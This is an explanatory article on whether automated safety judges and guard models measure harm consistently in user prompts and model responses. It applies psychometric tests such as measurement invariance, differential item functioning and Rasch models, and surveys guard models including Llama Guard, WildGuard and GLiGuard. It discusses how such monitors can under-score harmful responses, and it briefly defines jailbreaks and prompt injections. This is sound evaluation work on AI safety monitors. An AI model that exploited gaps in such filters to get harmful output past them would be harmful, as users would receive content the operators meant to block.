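# Whether automated safety judges measure harm the same way in user prompts and model responses

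## Safety judges and the two kinds of text they read

A safety judge is a language model that labels a text as harmful or safe, or grades how harmful it is. Companies run safety judges on live messages to and from chatbots. Researchers use them to evaluate thousands of model outputs, which is more than people can read. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call such judges "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale". Most are general-purpose models instructed to judge harm. Others, called guard models, are trained specifically for the task.

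A safety judge may assess what a user writes to a model (a prompt) or what the model writes back (a response). A text's role is whether it is a prompt or a response. Companies often set up a judge the same way for both roles.

Databricks, a data-platform company, sells a product in which one language model, with one set of instructions, judges the safety of both user requests and model replies. Databricks' *Tutorial* on adding safety checks to a model, a feature still in beta, has an administrator select a check named Unsafe Content and apply it in two phases. The check runs on the user's request before the model receives it, and on the model's reply before the user receives it. An older page, *Safety judge & scorer*, showed the same arrangement in code, with a developer calling the function `is_safe` once on the application's response and once on the user's question.

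When an administrator moves a check from requests to responses in MLflow, an open-source toolkit, the editor replaces the request placeholder with the response placeholder. It updates the instructions this way "so they remain correct", according to MLflow's *Guardrails*. This assumes that instructions that work for what people ask will also work for what models answer. Not every developer assumes this. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a system with one guard model for prompts and another for responses.

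### What goes into a judge and what comes out

In the standard set-up that Alloula and colleagues describe, a judge takes a text and a safety policy and labels the text safe or unsafe. The policy describes in ordinary language what counts as unsafe. To choose a label, the judge has to work out which kind of harm the text touches on, if any, and how severe it is, then apply the policy's rule for that combination. In their example, the statement that women have historically been discriminated against falls under "violence and hate", but it is neutral information, so its severity is low and the right label is safe.

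Two judges can measure the same level of harm in a text and still differ on whether to flag it, because one has a lower threshold for flagging.

Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* describes a commercial judge that receives the policy and the required output format in one message and the text in a second. It returns a true-or-false flag, an optional confidence between 0 and 1 and, when the flag is true, a short reason. The judge applies the same policy to prompts and responses, but only a prompt can come with recent turns of the conversation (ten by default). The judge receives a response alone, so it would get a reply like "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" without the question it answers.

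Some researchers give the judge the prompt as well as the response. The judge in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) grades the two together on a scale from 0 to 5, so it can penalise an exchange whose response looks harmless by itself. But this grade doesn't separate the harm of the response from the harm of the prompt.

Many developers also add a few labelled examples to the judge's instructions, a technique called few-shot prompting. These few-shot examples come after the policy and before the text to be judged, and might include one text labelled "safe" and one labelled "unsafe". Adding them changes the prompt but not the model's weights, which makes this one of the easiest ways to adapt a judge. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models used such examples as cues to which labels exist and what form the answer should take.

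The few-shot examples given to a judge can also be either prompts or responses. A developer who is unhappy with how a judge handles responses can use responses as examples. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) tried both kinds of example, in sets of one safe and one unsafe text.

### A scale for harm, and a question about it

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that evaluations typically treat safety as a single property that a text either has or lacks. Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, instead grades text on a scale from 0 to 7 in each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and one text can score in several categories.

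Microsoft's *Harm categories* illustrates the violence scale with examples. A remark that lions and tigers are prone to killing one another is at level 1. "Some people just need to be slapped" is at level 3, and the claim that victims of abuse deserve to be hit is at level 4. A bomb threat against a hospital, with the explosives ready, is at level 7.

Few applications need eight levels, so the service can merge neighbouring levels in pairs. Hu and colleagues use the same pairs for their four labels: 0 for safe (raw levels 0 and 1), 1 for low (2 and 3), 2 for medium (4 and 5) and 3 for high (6 and 7). Most of these sources call the grade "severity", but "harm level" is less ambiguous, because in the literature on testing a "severe" rater is a strict one.

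Suppose, then, that a prompt and a response both get level 2 for violence. Are they equally harmful?

By Microsoft's definitions, a harmful request and a harmful answer may well belong at the same level. The four-level scale for its content filters counts a text as medium violence if it seeks advice on how to commit a violent act or provides instructions for one. A user who asks how to injure a neighbour's dog and a model that explains how to do it therefore end up at the same level, by design. But Microsoft also describes the level as an indication of "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content", and on that reading the two texts look rather different, because showing the question to a model gives nobody a dangerous method, while showing the answer to a person does. Someone might reply that the question deserves at least as much concern because it reveals an intention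 to do harm and the answer doesn't, and the shared level doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Even if the definitions are perfect, a judge could apply the scale differently to prompts and responses. If experts agreed that a certain prompt and a certain response were both at level 2, a judge could still give the prompt a 2 and the response a 1, perhaps because the response is longer, more polite, or written like an encyclopedia. Psychometricians worry about the same problem when two groups of people take one test, and they say a test without this problem has measurement invariance.

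### What depends on the answer

The most obvious use of safety judges is filtering. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* page offers the service for content from "both foundation models and humans", and other vendors build on it. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, for example, filters requests and responses by thresholds on the Azure scale. A company that sets both thresholds at level 2 presumably wants to be equally strict with prompts and responses. If its judge grades responses one level too low, the filter blocks only responses that are actually at level 3 or above, and level-2 responses reach users.

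Checking only the prompts is a poor substitute for judging responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected seven models' answers to prompts from public datasets, 41,944 pairs in all. Prompts labelled "malicious" still got a safe answer at least 93% of the time, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any of the models. A filter that blocks every harmful-looking prompt would mostly block harmless exchanges, so it is important to judge responses accurately.

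Researchers also compare the two scores to see whether a model's response is more or less harmful than the user's prompt. Microsoft's study of 1,250 paired prompts and responses does this, using human labels for its central results. The comparison is less reliable with a judge's labels. If a model only repeated the user's words, and the judge graded responses one level lower than prompts, the scores would show the model reducing harm even though the content was unchanged.

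A judge's errors can distort comparisons between models even though all the scored texts are responses. A constant error cancels out, but the error may vary between responses. For example, if a judge overestimates the harm in a careful explanation because it contains alarming words, a model that refuses in one line will seem safer than one that refuses and explains why, although neither has helped anyone do harm.

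### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels, which they treat as correct. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two agree. It is the most natural measure but one of the least useful for this subject, because it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of texts that are actually harmful.

In a hypothetical case, people have labelled 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses. Half of the prompts are harmful, but only 4% of the responses are. In both sets, the judge catches 80% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

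| | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the judge flags it | 400 | 32 |
| Harmful, and the judge misses it | 100 | 8 |
| Safe, but the judge flags it | 25 | 48 |
| Safe, and the judge passes it | 475 | 912 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 94% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Macro F1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.51 |

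Recall is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. On the responses, only 32 of the judge's 80 flags are right. Its false-positive rate is still 5%, but there are so many safe responses that 5% of them outnumber all the harmful ones.

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low. Accuracy on the responses is still very high, but a judge that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy, 96%, with a recall of zero. Real results can also combine high accuracy with a low F1. When Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge responses, its accuracy was 0.934 and its F1 was 0.312.

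The F1 in the table treats "harmful" as the positive class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. With two labels, the easy "safe" class pulls the average up. With four harm levels, three of the labels are harmful and only one is safe, and a judge that confuses low with medium harm scores lower even if it correctly identifies the text as harmful.

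Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the judge flags 8% of the responses and the human labellers call 4% harmful. Two labellers who flagged responses at random at those rates would agree on 88.6% of them. The observed agreement of 94.4% is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.51.

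The judge in this example makes no distinction between prompts and responses, yet its F1 drops from 0.86 on prompts to 0.53 on responses. A lower F1 on responses is therefore weak evidence by itself that a judge measures harm differently in the two. Such gaps are easy to find. *HaloGuard 2.0* compares its prompt and response guards, at the same model size, on three benchmarks that label both kinds of text. On a 100-point scale, F1 is 98.7 for prompts and 96.4 for responses on HarmBench, 87.9 and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, and 95.9 and 71.9 on WildGuard.

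The paper attributes the large WildGuard gap to low recall on harmful responses. This is more informative than a drop in precision, because a change in the base rate affects precision but not recall. But recall can also fall because the harmful responses are milder than the harmful prompts and so easier to miss. The comparison also involves two guards with different training, so it cannot show how a single judge's behavior changes when the only difference is whether the text is a prompt or a response.

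## How to test whether a scale means the same in two groups

A low average score on responses can mean that the responses are mild or that the judge scores responses too low. Psychometricians have methods for telling these apart. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, had to check that people in Minnesota and China used a mood questionnaire in the same way before comparing their ratings.

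Their methods also apply to safety judging if we match its parts to those of an exam. In an exam, examinees from groups such as men and women answer items, and raters sometimes grade the answers. In safety judging, the examinees are texts, grouped by role as user prompts or model responses. The items are the rubric questions that a judge answers about each text, and the judges are the raters. The construct, meaning the property that the score should measure, is harm instead of ability.

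### Equal harm, equal scores

The usual definition of measurement invariance appears in Meredith (1993), *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which credits it to an earlier psychometrician, Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

A scale means the same in two groups if F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the score, w is the amount of the construct (here, harm), v is the group (prompt or response), and F is the distribution of scores. In other words, if you already know how harmful a text is, learning that it is a response should tell you nothing more about the score it will get. Suppose a judge gives 70% of prompts that are truly at level 2 a score of 2, 20% a 1 and 10% a 3. It must give responses at level 2 those same scores in the same proportions, not just the same average score.

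Under this definition, a judge can be invariant even if responses are much milder than prompts overall. A finding of invariance applies only to the groups tested. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between the sexes but not once each sex is split by age. Similarly, a judge could measure harm the same way in prompts and responses overall but differently in long responses.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use Meredith's definition to criticise researchers who give language models human personality tests. They write that scores can be compared between populations only if invariance holds, and that when it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Either explanation could apply to harm scores. A judge may score responses incorrectly, or "harm" may refer to different properties in prompts and responses.

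### Four degrees of invariance

The definition refers to a quantity that nobody observes, so researchers need a model that links it to the scores. The simplest is the factor model, which has one equation for each item:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The intercept is the expected score of a text with no harm. The loading is how much the expected score rises when harm rises by one unit. Suppose a rubric question has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1 for prompts. If the loading for responses is also 1 but the intercept is −0.5, every response is expected to score half a level lower than an equally harmful prompt. If the intercept for responses is also 0 but the loading is 0.7, the expected score is 0.3 lower for a response at harm level 1 and 0.9 lower at level 3, so the gap is largest for the most harmful responses.

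Researchers test invariance in stages, and each stage requires more of the equation to match in the two groups.

| Degree | What has to match for prompts and responses | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which construct | Only the general structure of the scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each role: a one-point gap between two prompts means as much as one between two responses |
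| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average harm of prompts and responses |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Individual texts, for example against a cutoff |

Psychometricians disagree about which level of invariance in this table a researcher needs. Many compare group averages once they have scalar invariance, which Meredith calls "strong". Meredith argued that fairness requires strict invariance, because without it two equally qualified applicants can have different chances of selection. Wu, Li and Zumbo also treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs.

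Whether unequal scatter in a safety judge's scores matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a filter blocks every text that scores 2 or more, and some type of mild text averages 1.2 both in prompts and in responses. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, the filter blocks about 2% of those prompts and 16% of those responses. That difference is acceptable to a researcher who only wants the average harm of each role, but probably not to users whose harmless answers are blocked.

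To test a stage, a researcher fits the model to both groups twice, first letting the parameters being tested differ between groups and then forcing them to be equal. The chi-square statistic measures how badly each version fits the data. Forcing equality cannot improve the fit, so the researcher tests how much the statistic increases. If the parameters really are equal, the increase follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of parameters held equal.

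In Meredith's example, 86 women and 71 men took twelve cognitive tests. Forcing the error variances to be equal raised chi-square by 8.04 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.018), which is modest evidence that they differ. When Meredith also required the underlying abilities to account for all the differences in average scores between the sexes, chi-square rose from 143.27 to 191.05 for only eight more degrees of freedom. So on some tests, men and women differed in ways that the abilities couldn't explain. Meredith attributed the gap on one of these, the Information test, to the men's better education.

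With thousands of texts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers usually also look at the size of the misfit and which item causes it. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists several ways to find that item, including the modification index, which estimates how much chi-square would fall if the researcher removed one constraint. One or two mismatched items needn't prevent a comparison. Reise and colleagues treat partial invariance, where only some of the items match, as another way to get a common scale.

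### Bias in a single item

Test developers often examine items one at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if members of two groups who are equal on the construct have different expected scores on the item. A real difference between the groups on the construct is called impact and is not a flaw in the item. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, make this distinction first and conclude from it that we need "to compare the comparable".

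For a judge that only flags or passes a text, a logistic curve can describe how the chance of a flag rises with harm:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the harm in the text. The flagging threshold b is the harm at which the judge flags half of the texts, and the slope a is how sharply the judge separates texts just below the threshold from texts just above it. For example, an invented judge might have a = 1.79 and b = 1.77 for prompts. Its curve for responses could differ in at least two ways.

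| True harm level | Prompts flagged | Responses flagged, higher threshold | Responses flagged, flatter slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 43% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 75% |

With the higher threshold (b = 2.23, same slope), the judge shows uniform DIF, because it is more lenient towards responses than towards prompts at every level. With the flatter slope (a = 0.69, b = 1.42), it shows nonuniform DIF. It flags too many mild responses and too few severe ones, and treats the two roles the same at level 2. An operator could correct uniform DIF by lowering the cutoff for responses, but no single cutoff would correct the flatter curve.

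Meredith suspected that item bias usually comes from a second property that is unrelated to the purpose of the test and differs between the groups. For a judge, that property might be length or politeness. The judge could be marking down all long texts, both prompts and responses, and would then seem biased against responses only because they tend to be longer. A DIF test would correctly detect the difference but would not identify its cause.

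### The Mantel-Haenszel test, worked by hand

Holland and Thayer (1988), in *Differential Item Performance and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, brought Mantel and Haenszel's 1959 method to exams. The method sorts people into strata of equal ability and compares the groups only within each stratum.

Suppose experts have graded 300 prompts and 300 responses, all harmful to some degree. The hypothetical judge with the higher threshold for responses then evaluates all 600.

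| Expert level | Prompts flagged (A) | Prompts passed (B) | Responses flagged (C) | Responses passed (D) | Odds ratio AD/BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 144 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 144 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 2.25 |
| All texts | 212 | 88 | 88 | 212 | 5.80 |

The judge flags 71% of the prompts and 29% of the responses. Even an unbiased judge would flag more of the prompts, because over half of the prompts are at level 3 and over half of the responses are at level 1.

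The common odds ratio combines the strata. Each one contributes AD/N to the numerator and BC/N to the denominator, where N is the number of texts in it (here always 200):

(5.76 + 18 + 5.76) / (2.56 + 8 + 2.56) = 29.52 / 13.12 = 2.25

At equal harm, the odds of a flag are 2.25 times as high for a prompt as for a response. To check whether chance could explain this, the test compares the 212 flags on prompts with the 195.6 expected if role made no difference within a stratum. The resulting chi-square is 13.1 on one degree of freedom, and a fair judge would produce a value at least that large about three times in ten thousand.

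The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam, multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35 to get a value called delta. Here delta is −2.35 × 0.81 = −1.91. On an exam, a negative delta means the item disadvantages the second group. That description is misleading for a safety judge, because low scores help responses get through the filter.

ETS sorts items into three classes by the size of delta. Class A is negligible, class B starts at a delta of 1 (0.43 logits, the units of the log odds ratio), and class C starts at 1.5 (0.64 logits). The classification also depends on statistical evidence. According to Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a manual page for a statistics program, the bias of a class C item has to exceed roughly 0.43 logits plus two standard errors. The invented judge's bias is 0.81 logits with a standard error of 0.22, which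 puts it in class B because it is below the required 0.87. With twice as many texts in the same proportions, the standard error would drop to 0.16 and the same bias would be in class C.

Dorans and Holland describe a second procedure used at ETS, standardization, which can give the answer in percentage points, a more familiar unit than deltas for most people who run a filter. If the judge had flagged responses at the rates it applied to prompts of the same level, it would have flagged 32 + 60 + 36 = 128 of them. It flagged 88, and the difference of 40 is 13% of the responses. Of the original gap of 41 percentage points, about 13 are therefore bias and 28 are impact.

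The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss a nonuniform bias. If the judge with the flatter slope had read the same 600 texts, its odds ratios at the bottom and top levels would have been on opposite sides of 1, and the common odds ratio would have been about 0.90. Delta would be 0.24, well within class A, even though this judge flags mild responses at more than twice the rate of mild prompts. *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Mantel-Haenszel Procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) notes that the test was not designed to detect DIF that varies with the level of the trait.

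### Logistic regression

Swaminathan and Rogers had proposed a more general test in 1990. It predicts the log odds of a flag from the harm level, the role and the product of the two:

log odds of a flag = β0 + β1 × harm + β2 × role + β3 × harm × role

Role is 0 for a prompt and 1 for a response. The researcher first fits the equation with harm alone, then adds role, then adds the product of harm and role. If the role term improves the fit, the judge has a uniform bias. If the product improves it further, the size or direction of the bias depends on how harmful the text is. For a judge that gives grades from 0 to 3 instead of flags, the same terms can predict the odds of a grade at or above each level.

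The numbers in the worked example fit this equation exactly, with β1 = 1.79, β2 = −0.81 and β3 = 0. The role coefficient, β2, equals −ln 2.25, so the two methods agree. Dividing 0.81 by 1.79 gives 0.45, which is the bias measured in harm levels. A response has to be almost half a level more harmful than a prompt for this judge to be equally likely to flag it.

For the judge with the flatter slope, the role coefficient β2 is 2.20 and the product term's coefficient β3 is −1.10. β2 is the predicted gap between responses and prompts when harm is 0. The gap falls by 1.10 with each harm level and is 0 at level 2, so someone who read β2 alone could wrongly conclude that the judge is very strict with responses in general. When a model contains an interaction, it is sensible to report the predicted gap at each harm level.

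### Several judges at once

The methods above examine one judge. Exam boards with many raters often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, set out in a Chicago dissertation. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, write it this way:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives category k instead of the one below it. For a safety judge, B is the harm of the text, D is how hard it is for any text to score high on this rubric question, C is the judge's flagging threshold, and F_k is the added difficulty of moving up to category k from the one below. Rasch papers call C the rater's "severity", although a safety judge with a high C rarely gives high harm scores and so is lenient in the everyday sense.

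Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for laboratory technicians, in which 15 trained judges scored 287 candidates on a scale from 0 to 3. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. One candidate with 25 points out of 45 turned out to be slightly more able than another with 33, because stricter judges had scored the first.

A bias towards one role needs a further term:

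log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k − G

G is how far this judge's threshold for texts in this role departs from its usual threshold. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists this effect, "differential leniency/severity", among five that researchers can study with the model. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes on language exams, gives the example of individual raters who affect the scores of male and female examinees differently.

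The model only works if the judges score some of the same material. Linacre and colleagues warn against having one judge score every answer to one item while another judge scores every answer to the next, since a low average could then come from a hard item or a strict judge. A system with one guard model for prompts and another for responses, such as HaloGuard 2.0, has the same problem, because its ordinary scores can't distinguish a strict guard from a harmful batch of texts. To separate the two, both guards would have to score some prompts and some responses.

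Even with overlap, the model can't separate a bias that all the judges share from the harmfulness of the responses. If ten judges all score responses half a logit too low, the model can fit their scores just as well by making every response half a logit less harmful and setting G to zero, so the shared bias ends up in B. The model can estimate only how the judges differ from one another in their treatment of responses. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater in the model as "an independent expert", but language models that learned from much the same text may be a good deal less independent than a panel of examiners. One remedy is to tie their scores to a scale that people have already calibrated, as researchers have done with nine language models and a scale for hate speech.

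The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider this unrealistic. They let raters differ in how sharply they distinguish high from low, and give each rater a separate bias for each subject. To capture nonuniform DIF, the model similarly needs to let a judge's slope differ by text role, because G shifts the judge's whole curve without changing its slope.

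Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply this approach to language models, though for the quality of summaries and not for harm. They had 17 language models grade 1,600 news summaries on four questions, then fitted the statistical model separately to those grades and to grades from people. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The researchers also measured how far the grades strayed from the statistical model's prediction for each summary and question. These deviations correlated at only 0.15 between language models and people. The mismatch depended heavily on the question. For consistency, 75% of the summaries were hard for the language models by this measure and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. These differences remained after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, which is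 a reason to examine rubric questions separately before adding them up.

### What to match on

Every DIF test needs a matching variable, a measure used to identify equally harmful texts. Exam researchers usually use the total score on all items, which is convenient but includes the items that may be biased.

Suppose a judge scores each text on five rubric questions, and all five scores are equally sensitive to harm. On some of the questions, the judge scores every model response one point too low. A researcher matches prompts and responses by total score and then compares them on each question.

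| Questions with the bias | Apparent gap on those questions | Apparent gap on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 of 5 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | none left |

In the first row, a response with the same total as a prompt is actually one point more harmful, spread over five questions. So the four sound questions seem to favour responses by 0.2 each, and the faulty one looks slightly less biased than it is. With three faulty questions, the two sound ones appear the most biased. When all five are faulty, no bias is visible, because every response has been matched with a less harmful prompt.

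Purification is the standard remedy. The researcher removes the question with the largest apparent gap from the total, matches the texts again on the remaining questions, and repeats until no question stands out. If only one of the five questions is faulty, it is removed first, the other four then show no gap, and the removed question shows its true gap of −1. With three faulty questions, the procedure removes the two sound ones and stops, because the remaining three are perfectly consistent with one another. Purification therefore relies on most of the questions being sound, which the researcher can't confirm from the data.

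The alternative is to match only on anchor items, which are items the researcher has outside reasons to trust in both groups. For harm, an anchor might be a narrow factual question, such as whether the text names a specific poison. Broad questions about danger or intent are riskier, because a judge may well apply them differently to requests and answers.

Expert labels avoid this circularity, but experts make mistakes too. In another version of the 600-text example, the judge is perfectly fair and flags 20%, 60% and 90% of the texts at levels 1, 2 and 3, whether they are prompts or responses. The experts label every level-2 text correctly, but they also give a 2 to a tenth of the texts at levels 1 and 3. Most of the mislabelled prompts are really at level 3, while most of the mislabelled responses are really at level 1. As a result, among texts labelled 2, the judge flags 63% of the prompts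 and 56% of the responses. This seven-point gap in apparent bias comes entirely from the experts' mistakes and the difference in base rates.

Coarse harm levels can also make impact, a real difference in harm between the two groups, look like DIF, even when every level is assigned correctly. Allen and Donoghue (1992), in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, used simulations to compare matching on every total score (thin) with matching on pooled bands of scores (thick). Matching on a four-level harm scale is thick. If the prompts at level 2 tend to be near the top of the level and the responses near the bottom, some of the real difference in harm remains within the level and looks like DIF.

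### When a judge returns one score per text

Most safety judges give a text a single flag or grade, which amounts to a test with one item. In the factor model, the gap between the average scores of responses and prompts is then

gap in scores = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in harm

Suppose the loading is 1 and a judge averages 1.8 on prompts and 1.2 on responses. The gap of −0.6 could come entirely from a real difference in harm or entirely from bias. It could also come from a bias of −1.0 on responses that are in fact 0.4 more harmful than the prompts. Scoring a million more texts would give a very precise estimate of the gap but wouldn't show how much of it is bias. Mignemi and colleagues note that asking raters for a single score saves them work but limits what anyone can learn about how the raters affect the ratings.

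A researcher who has an outside measure of harm, such as the human labels that Hu and colleagues have for their prompts and responses, can match items on harm and run the tests above. The result depends on how the labellers graded. If they graded prompts more strictly than responses, a judge that copies them will pass, and a judge that treats the two equally will seem biased.

The other way out is to get several items from the judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do this by rewording the judge's instructions. They use the original prompt and three variants, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms, and treat each as an item. Their graded response model gives the chance of a score of at least k:

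P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Each of the four variants has its own slope α and thresholds β_k, but a text's quality θ is the same for all four. The consistency measure starts with how much θ varies among texts with the same score within each variant, then divides the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. A value below 0.1 counts as acceptable. None of the seven judges tested was acceptable on every criterion. For grading the fluency of summaries, the value was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

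This is a good test of whether small changes in wording affect a judge's scores, but it can't show whether the judge treats two kinds of text alike. If a judge scores responses one level too low under all four wordings, the model lowers θ for every response and the consistency looks excellent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture a judge's preference for its own writing, for long answers or for answers in a certain position, and they name DIF analysis of these biases as future work. That analysis could also test for bias by text role. But with reworded prompts as the only items, it would find only biases that change with the wording, so it would still need human labels or rubric questions that ask about different things.

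## Harm in a request and harm in an answer, as guard models define them

The tests for equal scoring assume that a prompt and a response can be equally harmful, which is part of what configural invariance requires. The assumption isn't obviously true if a request is harmful because of the intention it reveals and an answer is harmful because of the method it supplies.

Developers of guard models have had to decide whether harm means the same thing in a user prompt as in a model response, because they must instruct both human labellers and the models on what counts as harmful in each.

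### What the definitions count

Meta's guard model Llama Guard was, to its developers' knowledge, the first to treat judging prompts and judging responses as separate tasks. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) calls them "arguably two distinct tasks" because users mostly ask for information and help, while AI agents provide them. But the same model did both, using the same six categories of harm, and only the instruction changed, from checking "User" messages to checking "Agent" messages. In the paper's example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is safe, but the agent's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is unsafe.

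The categories mostly describe statements that encourage harm or could help people commit it. These descriptions fit answers better than questions, since a person who asks how to make a bomb isn't helping anyone make one. One rule applies only to answers. If someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, a reply without links to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive".

Llama Guard still performed about equally well in both roles. Meta's red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and a response to each, and marked 48% of the prompts and 53% of the responses unsafe. On texts held out from training, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses. AUPRC summarises precision over all possible cutoffs. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the base rate, which is the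 share of texts labelled unsafe. The base rates for prompts and responses were similar, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But the result shows only that one model can learn both sets of labels, which it could do whether they measured one construct or two.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, told labellers to judge responses "under the same rules as the user query". The rules cover hateful or explicit language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy violations. A query is harmful if it "requests" such content, and a response is harmful if it "includes" it. The harm in a prompt therefore depends on what a model would write if it did as asked, which the labeller has to imagine.

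Three people labelled each of WildGuard's 1,725 test pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was harmful and 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal. The finished guard had an F1 of 88.9 on prompts and 75.4 on responses, on a 100-point scale. GPT-4 showed a similar gap, 87.9 against 77.3, but it judged prompts by whether reasonable policies would allow an assistant to answer, and responses by whether they were harmful, provided they weren't refusals. The gap therefore can't show how GPT-4 treats a prompt and a response of equal harm.

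Current guards still label prompts and responses separately, even when one call produces both labels. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) takes a prompt, an optional response and an optional policy, and returns one safety label for the prompt and another for the response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a separate set of instructions for each role. Both sets allow a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, but only the response instructions have the guard judge whether the text is a refusal.

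The two verdicts can also follow different rules inside one model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard that labels a text safe or unsafe and can then override its own label. A prompt becomes unsafe if the guard finds a category of harm or a jailbreak strategy, which is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. A response becomes safe if the guard detects a refusal. For their benchmark results, however, the researchers used only the safety label and the harm category for both prompts and responses, because this gave the best average F1.

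*RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 63.6% of harmful requests but only 52.5% of harmful responses, though the responses may have been milder than the requests.

### Why the labels of a prompt and its response disagree

The distinction would matter less if harmful prompts reliably led to harmful responses. Ram Vikas Mishra and colleagues tested whether they do in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, using 6,000 prompts from four public sources. AdvBench supplied harmful instructions, and Chatbot Arena supplied ordinary requests. The other two, deepset and xTRam1, supplied harmless prompts and prompt injections, texts meant to make a model disregard its instructions. Seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered every prompt.

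Each prompt kept the label from its source. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether each response complied with a malicious intent. They dropped 56 pairs for which it gave no clear label, leaving 41,944.

Two people then checked 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model. Gemini's labels matched the first person's on 95.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.83) and the second's on 92.6% (kappa 0.67). The two people agreed with each other on 92.6% (kappa 0.66), so Gemini was about as consistent with them as they were with each other. The two people had different thresholds for flagging harm. The first marked 161 responses harmful and the second marked 103, while Gemini marked 163.

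Across the whole corpus, the prompt and response labels matched in only 50.46% of pairs (kappa 0.06). The published totals allow a rough estimate of where the mismatches were.

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled malicious | about 1,490 | about 20,730 |
| Prompt labelled benign | about 50 | about 19,680 |

More than 99% of the mismatches are safe answers to prompts labelled malicious. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful. At those rates, kappa can't exceed 0.065, even if every harmful response follows a malicious prompt. The observed kappa of 0.06 is therefore low but close to the maximum.

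None of this is evidence of a biased judge, because even a perfect judge would label a request for help with a burglary and a polite refusal differently. The two texts contain different amounts of harm, and psychometricians call this kind of difference "impact". The study also took its prompt labels from the source datasets and its response labels from Gemini, so it didn't apply one judge to both roles.

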